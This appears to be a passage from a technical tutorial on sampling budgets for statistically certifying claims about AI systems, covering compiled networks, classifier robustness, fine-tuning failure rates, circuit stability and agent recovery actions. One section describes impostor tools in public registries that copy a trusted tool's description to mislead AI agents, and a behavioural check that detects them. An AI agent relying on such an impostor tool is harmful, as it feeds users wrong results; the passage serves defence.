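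The success rate is high partly because they registered only claims that had looked true in a pilot. Each certificate also had its own 5% error allowance, so several of the 220 could be false. Every certified set also cleared its threshold on an independent sample of at least 5,000 prompt pairs, and none of 3,600 simulated audits of false claims in the six smaller models ended in a certificate. These results are better evidence than the success rate. The savings don't extend to the search, which together with the pilot took about eight million trials on stored activations, compared with 340,000 live trials for the certificates.

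Showing that no smaller set would suffice required ruling out every smaller one, using the rule for joint claims that needs no correction for the number of sets. This took about 1,000 trials for all the single heads in a model and 100,000 to 300,000 for all the pairs.

### Checking compiled models

*ProCerDCL* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential tests to compilers, which rewrite a neural network to run faster on a particular chip. Rewriting changes how the arithmetic is rounded, and the compiled network occasionally gives a different label from the original. The verifier runs both networks on randomly perturbed inputs. She accepts if she can show that their disagreement rate is at most θ, rejects if she can show that it is above θ + η, and otherwise gives no verdict. The probability of a wrong verdict in either direction is at most δ.

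With θ = 1%, η = 0.5% and δ = 1%, the test stops after at most 22,105 draws. One version computes a Clopper–Pearson interval after every draw, each with an error probability of 1%/22,105. It accepts a run without disagreements after 1,523 draws, whereas a single look would need 459. The other version uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all hold at once by Ville's inequality, and accepts such a run after about 850 draws.

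Li and colleagues compared their method with PROVERO, an earlier tool that divides δ among many tests on nested intervals. The comparison used a different property, how much random noise an input can take before the compiled network's label changes too often. On 50 inputs in each of four settings, PROVERO needed 3.6 to 4.2 times as many draws as their method. However, PROVERO always answers yes or no and may give either answer when the rate lies between θ and θ + η. In a fairer comparison, where a version of their method answered on the same terms, PROVERO needed 2.3 to 2.4 times as many draws.

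They also built a version in which many interval tests share one pool of draws. Without sharing, it needed about twice as many draws. Sharing is valid because they fix every test, including its thresholds and its portion of the allowed error probability, before the first draw. Each test then has the same error probability as if it ran alone, so the union bound applies. If the model or the distribution changes, they have to draw a new pool.

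The noise measurements involve selection because the method tries one noise level after another and reports the largest it accepts. Each level tested has a 1% error allowance, and a search can include 22 to 32 levels, so the union bound guarantees only 68% to 78% confidence in the reported level. Dividing the 1% among the levels restored 99% confidence, required about 1.5 times as many draws, and changed the reported level by less than 1%.

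Li and colleagues ran 840 checks comparing original and compiled networks, with θ = 0.1%. The method accepted 817, rejected four and gave no verdict on 19. In a separate test with a known compiler bug, it rejected the faulty version on all 30 inputs and accepted the repaired one on all 30. A second bug affected only some inputs, and the method accepted the faulty version on three of 30. The 1% error allowance applies to each check separately, so eight wrong acceptances among the 817 would be compatible with it. Li and colleagues note that a joint claim about many inputs would require dividing δ again.

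## Setting a sampling budget in practice

A verifier makes most decisions about a sampling budget before the first draw. The steps below apply to every kind of check described so far. Suppose she tests the 1,000 classifiers with an error allowance of 1%, and the developer will deploy whichever passing classifier runs fastest.

1. She writes down the claim, the set of cases and the way she will draw from it. Here the claim for each classifier is that fewer than 5% of the 10,000 listed rewordings change its label, and she draws uniformly from the list.
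2. She chooses the event whose probability has to stay below δ. The developer may pick any classifier that passes, so the event is that at least one false claim passes, and she needs bound B. Bound A would be enough if he had named one classifier beforehand. If he wanted to block every failing rewording, she would need bound C.
3. She justifies p. A false claim means that at least 5% of the rewordings fail, so the tolerance gives p = 0.05. In other checks p comes from a theorem or from a stated amount of cheating, as with SciCheck's 29 segments. If her check recognizes a failure only with probability q, she replaces p with pq.
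4. She counts the candidates. M is the number of classifiers she might end up certifying, which is 1,000, and not the number that still look promising after some draws.
5. She divides δ. Equal shares give each classifier 0.001%.
6. She computes K, which is 225.
7. She converts trials to evaluations and then to time or money. All 1,000 classifiers run on all 225 draws, which makes 225,000 evaluations. At 100 evaluations per second this takes 38 minutes, while the full check would take almost 28 hours.
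8. She fixes the stopping rule. She drops a classifier at its first confirmed failure, certifies one only after 225 clean draws, and does not let the developer submit repaired versions. If she wants to be able to certify earlier, she has to plan a sequential test from the start.

The table gives K for other values of p and M, still with δ = 1%.

| Candidates | p = 0.1 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
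| 1 | 44 | 90 | 459 |
| 1,000 | 110 | 225 | 1,146 |
| 1,000,000 | 175 | 360 | 1,833 |

Going from one candidate to a million multiplies the number of draws by about four, while making p ten times smaller multiplies it by more than ten. Justifying a larger p will therefore usually save more draws than shortening the list of candidates. But each candidate may have to be evaluated on every draw, so a million classifiers at p = 0.01 would take up to 1.8 billion evaluations.

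Dropping each classifier at its first failure can save much of that work. If 900 of the 1,000 classifiers fail on 5% of the rewordings, each of them takes 20 draws on average to fail. Even if the other 100 never fail and use all 225 draws, the total is about 40,500 evaluations instead of 225,000.

If K is more draws than she can run, she should weaken the claim. With 100 draws for the 1,000 classifiers, the formula gives a tolerance of 10.9% instead of 5%.

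### The risk of rejecting an acceptable model

A classifier that fails on ten of the 10,000 rewordings has a failure rate of 0.1%, far below the tolerance, so the claim about it is true. The probability that it passes all 225 draws is 0.999^225, or 79.8%, so the check rejects it about 20% of the time. If all 1,000 classifiers were this good, she would reject about 200 of them.

She can reduce this risk by making more draws and allowing a few failures. A classifier that fails 5% of the time must still have at most a 0.001% chance of passing, and the binomial sum for claims about rates gives the number of draws needed.

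| Failures accepted | Draws | Chance of rejecting a classifier that fails 0.1% of the time | Chance of rejecting one that fails 0.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 225 | 20% | 68% |
| 1 | 279 | 3.2% | 41% |
| 2 | 324 | 0.4% | 22% |
| 3 | 366 | 0.06% | 11% |

Allowing one failure takes 24% more draws and reduces the expected number of good classifiers she rejects from about 200 to 32. But if she considers a failure rate of 0.5% acceptable, she would reject too many good classifiers even with the plan that allows three failures. She should therefore set both an acceptable and an unacceptable failure rate, then choose the plan with the fewest draws that gives the probability of acceptance she wants at each rate.

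As with any such plan, she has to choose the row before she draws.

### When a trial is a training run

Some trials are so expensive that the budget decides whether anyone does the check at all. Fine-tuning adapts an existing language model to a task by training it further. Each run starts from a new random seed, so the result depends partly on chance, and some runs fail completely. Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, want publishers to report how often this happens. They use the word "recipe" for everything that determines the outcome except the random draw, and they count a run as failed if the resulting model scores below a stated threshold. Checking the failure rate is expensive because each trial is a complete training run.

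In one experiment, 36 recipes for detecting false answers were each trained 59 times. The threshold was 70% accuracy, averaged over true and false answers. The mean score was above the threshold for 27 recipes, but 15 of those fell below it in more than a tenth of their runs. The mean of only the first five runs was also above the threshold for 27 recipes. A recipe may almost never produce its mean score. One had a mean of 88%, but most of its runs scored about 97% and 12 of the 59 fell below the threshold. More runs would make the mean more precise, but it still wouldn't show how often runs fail.

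Their proposed "recipe card" instead gives the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate and records the claim as "established" if that bound is within the tolerance. By bound A, even a recipe that never fails needs at least 22 runs if δ and ε are both 10%, 59 if both are 5%, and 459 if both are 1%. Choi and colleagues recommend 22 or 59 runs, and suggest 459 for uses such as screening clinical text. On their hardware, 59 runs took about seven minutes for a model with 110 million parameters and 2.6 hours for one with 14.8 billion. With 459 runs, the larger model would take 20 hours.

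The minimum number of runs is a poor budget for a recipe that sometimes fails. At the 10% setting, the minimum is 22 runs, which gives a recipe that fails 5% of the time only a 32% chance of getting an established claim. With 59 runs, the card can allow two failures and the chance rises to 43%. The publisher needs 128 runs for an 80% chance.

Choi and colleagues used 59 runs for their own cards at the 10% setting. This is a slightly awkward choice because 59 runs allow only two failures, the same number as 52 runs, and allowing a third requires 65.

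| Runs (δ = ε = 10%) | Failures allowed | Chance of an established claim if 5% of runs fail | Same, if 10% of runs fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 0 | 32% | 10% |
| 52 | 2 | 51% | 9.7% |
| 59 | 2 | 43% | 6% |

The last seven runs make the test stricter than its stated error allowance requires, so it rejects acceptable recipes more often. But 59 clean runs also satisfy a reader who wants both numbers at 5%.

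The error allowance applies to each card separately. A joint allowance of 10% for all 36 recipes would require 56 runs of each recipe without a failure. With 59 runs, only recipes with no failures would meet that standard.

A card also covers only the data named on it. One training recipe had no failures in 59 runs on question-and-answer data, but when Choi and colleagues applied it to dialogues, 20 of 29 runs fell below the threshold. A user with new data is therefore testing a new claim, which needs its own sampling budget.

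### Thousands of decisions from the same samples

Researchers who look for the circuit behind a neural network's behavior usually start from a set of example inputs, and the circuit they find can change when they swap a few examples for similar ones. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) try to keep only the parts that don't depend on such changes. They delete each example with a fixed probability, run an existing search method on the rest, and repeat this many times. They include a neuron in the circuit if they can show that the method selects it with probability above a threshold τ, exclude it if they can show that the method leaves it out with probability above τ, and otherwise make no decision.

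A theorem about random deletions turns τ into a guarantee. If examples disappear with probability d, the decision stays the same under any

ln(1.5 − τ) / ln d

edits to the set of examples, rounded down, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. For τ = 0.95 and d = 0.6, the settings in their image experiments, this is 1.17, so the guarantee covers one edit. It concerns the stability of the circuit and would not show that the circuit explains the behavior correctly.

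ResNet-101, one of the image classifiers they studied, has 3,840 candidate neurons, and they want an error allowance of 0.1% for all the decisions together. If the method selects a neuron with probability τ or less, all n samples select it with probability at most τ^n. This is bound B with p = 1 − τ, so the smallest number of samples that can certify a neuron is

n ≥ (ln 3,840 + ln 1,000) / (−ln τ).

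| Threshold τ | Samples for one neuron | Samples for 3,840 neurons, by the formula | Minimum that Anani and colleagues report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 20 | 43 | 53 |
| 0.9 | 66 | 144 | 154 |

The formula requires 2.2 times as many samples to cover 3,840 neurons as to cover one, in line with the factor of about two that Anani and colleagues give. It also reproduces their highest possible threshold of 0.985 with 1,000 samples. But their minimum number of samples is ten higher than the formula's at both ends of the range.

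A likely reason for the difference is that the procedure has two stages. It uses a first batch of samples to guess whether each neuron belongs in or out, and a separate batch to test that guess. A first batch of ten would account for the difference exactly, though this is only an inference from the arithmetic. A different error allowance can't explain the difference, because it would add over three times as many samples at τ = 0.9 as at τ = 0.7.

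The experiments used 1,000 samples. For τ = 0.95 the formula gives a minimum of 296, but that is enough only if the neuron is present in every sample. With 1,000 samples, a neuron can be absent from up to 18 and still be certified. The larger budget therefore serves the same purpose as accepting a few failures when testing classifiers.

Running the whole search 1,000 times would take about 1,000 seconds for one image class, compared with one second for a single run. Anani and colleagues reduce the total to 2.4 seconds by computing each image's scores once, storing them and combining them differently for each sample. It is worth checking whether the trials can share most of their work before cutting their number.

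### When candidates differ by a margin

AI agents often choose tools, such as a weather service, from public registries by reading their descriptions. Anyone can copy a trusted tool's description and attach it to a program that behaves differently. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies tools by their behavior instead. It records the trusted tool's responses to up to 512 test inputs. Later, it secretly picks some of these inputs at random and sends them to every candidate. It chooses the candidate whose responses are closest to the record on average, or none if no candidate is close enough or two are about equally close.

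The distance between two responses runs from 0 to 1. The margin γ is the difference between the average distance of the closest wrong tool and that of the right one. If every measured average is within γ/2 of its true value, the right tool comes out closest. By Hoeffding's inequality, one average is off by γ/2 or more with probability at most 2e^(−Kγ²/2). Adding this up over M candidates gives the budget

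K > (2/γ²) ln(2M/δ).

For δ = 5%, the number of test inputs is as follows.

| Candidate tools | Margin 0.5 | Margin 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48 | 1,199 |
| 1,000 | 85 | 2,120 |
| 1,000,000 | 141 | 3,501 |

A margin five times smaller takes 25 times as many inputs. Each tool has to run on every input, so testing 1,000 tools takes 85,000 calls even with a margin of 0.5.

Chen and colleagues prove that the inverse-square growth is unavoidable when responses are noisy. If the right tool always gives exactly the recorded response, the verifier can rule out a tool after a single mismatch. Bound B then applies, with p equal to the share of inputs on which a wrong tool's response differs from the recorded one. For 1,000 tools and a share of 10%, it gives 94 inputs instead of 2,120.

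Their tests with random inputs show the value of a larger margin. They replaced ten tools with altered versions, eight of which differed from the original on at least some recorded inputs. When they counted any difference between responses as a full mismatch, 64 inputs were enough to refuse all eight replacements in every draw. With a graded distance, in which a small change in a long response counts for little, they needed 512 inputs, and the margin for some tools was only a quarter or a fifth as large. Sharper tests, added after they saw these results, halved the number of inputs needed in both cases.

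The other two replacements passed at every budget because none of the recorded inputs exposed the change, so p was zero for those tools. In a separate experiment, an agent worked on 16 tasks with altered tools, and the check reduced the number of tasks affected by wrong responses from 15 to 9. All the remaining wrong responses came from those two tools. More draws from the same inputs would not have helped, so the only remedy was to write better test inputs.

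For a check that can decline to choose, the guarantee limits the probability of a wrong choice to δ across all cases, including those where it declines. The error rate among the choices it makes can therefore be higher than δ. If the check chooses in only 15% of cases, δ = 5% would allow a third of its choices to be wrong. A report on such a check should include how often it declined to choose.

### Near ties

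When an AI agent fails partway through a task, the program that runs it might retry the step, verify the result so far or hand the task to another agent. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, study how to tell which action works best. They restart from a saved copy of the failed state and run each action n times, and each of these runs is a branch. They certify an action as the best if its measured success rate exceeds every other by more than

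2√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n)),

where M is the number of actions. This again combines Hoeffding's inequality with the union bound.

In simulations with known success rates, the sampled check certified an action that was 40 percentage points better than the others 40.5% of the time with 64 branches per action and 97.9% with 128. When the lead was six points, it certified the better action less than 0.1% of the time, even with 512 branches. There were no false certificates.

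The formula explains the second result. For three actions and δ = 5%, the required lead with 512 branches is 13.7 points, more than twice the true one. According to Xu and colleagues, the rule succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ once

n > 8 ln(2M/δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the true lead. That is 240 branches per action for a lead of 40 points and 10,639 for a lead of six.

Part of this is because Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, but 512 branches would be too few even with a sharper test. By the usual normal approximation, comparing two actions that succeed about half the time takes roughly 1,100 branches each for an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference. Xu and colleagues report that differences of five to ten points are typical in this kind of experiment, so most current evaluations are too small to show which action is better.

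No budget is large enough to prove that two actions are exactly tied, because a tiny change in either success rate would break the tie, and no finite number of branches can rule out such a change. A rule with error allowance δ therefore certifies an exact tie with probability at most δ. The verifier can avoid this problem in the first step of her plan by claiming only that an action is within, say, five percentage points of the best. That claim remains true in a tie, and the budget it requires doesn't depend on how close the actions are.

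Evaluators sometimes check instead whether separate sets of runs pick the same winner. Xu and colleagues show that this check can be badly misleading. On 12 real failed tasks, with one run per action, two sets of runs for one model agreed on the best actions 85.4% of the time, but the chosen actions succeeded only 1.4% of the time. Usually every action had failed, so both sets recorded the same three-way tie.

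### What a certificate should disclose

Readers can recompute a budget only if they have all the numbers behind it. The ten extra samples in *Certified Circuits* are harmless, but readers have to guess the reason for them because one number is unstated.

The recipe card is a good model for such a disclosure. It lists the base model, the training and evaluation data, the bar, the tolerance, the error allowance, the number of runs and the score of every run. It also names who chose these limits and who accepted them, since the people affected by a failed model often did neither. A reader who has the counts can apply her own standard. For example, 59 clean runs let her conclude that the failure rate is at most 3.8% if she accepts δ = 10%, or at most 4.95% if she wants δ = 5%.

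For the 1,000 classifiers, suppose the verifier chose the plan that accepts one failure. Her certificate should contain at least the following.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Fewer than 5% of the listed rewordings change the label |
| Cases and draws | 10,000 rewordings (list attached), drawn uniformly with replacement, the same draws for every classifier |
| Candidates | 1,000 classifiers, all fixed before the first draw |
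| Error allowance | 1% for any false certificate, in equal shares |
| Source of p | The 5% tolerance |
| Check | Exact comparison of two labels, with every failure repeated once |
| Plan | 279 draws, at most one failure, no early acceptance |
| Results | The number of failures and draws for each classifier, including those she rejected |
| Cost | At most 279,000 evaluations, not counting repeats |

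A reader can calculate from these entries that a classifier with a 5% failure rate passes with probability 0.00096%, and that the chance of any of 1,000 such classifiers passing is within the 1% allowance. If the check relied on a judge, the certificate would also need to include the judge's error rates and how the verifier measured them. If the cases came in groups, it would need to include whether she drew groups or single cases. She should also publish the random seed, but only after the test, because a developer who knew it beforehand could prepare for the draws.

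Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no outsider can confirm that a recipe card counts every run, including the bad ones. An auditor who has the recipe and the data can still catch a large misstatement with few runs. Suppose a card puts the failure rate at no more than 3.8%, and three of her first ten runs fail. At a true rate of 3.8%, three or more failures in ten runs would happen only about 0.5% of the time. To support the 3.8% figure independently at the same error allowance, she would need 59 runs without a failure.
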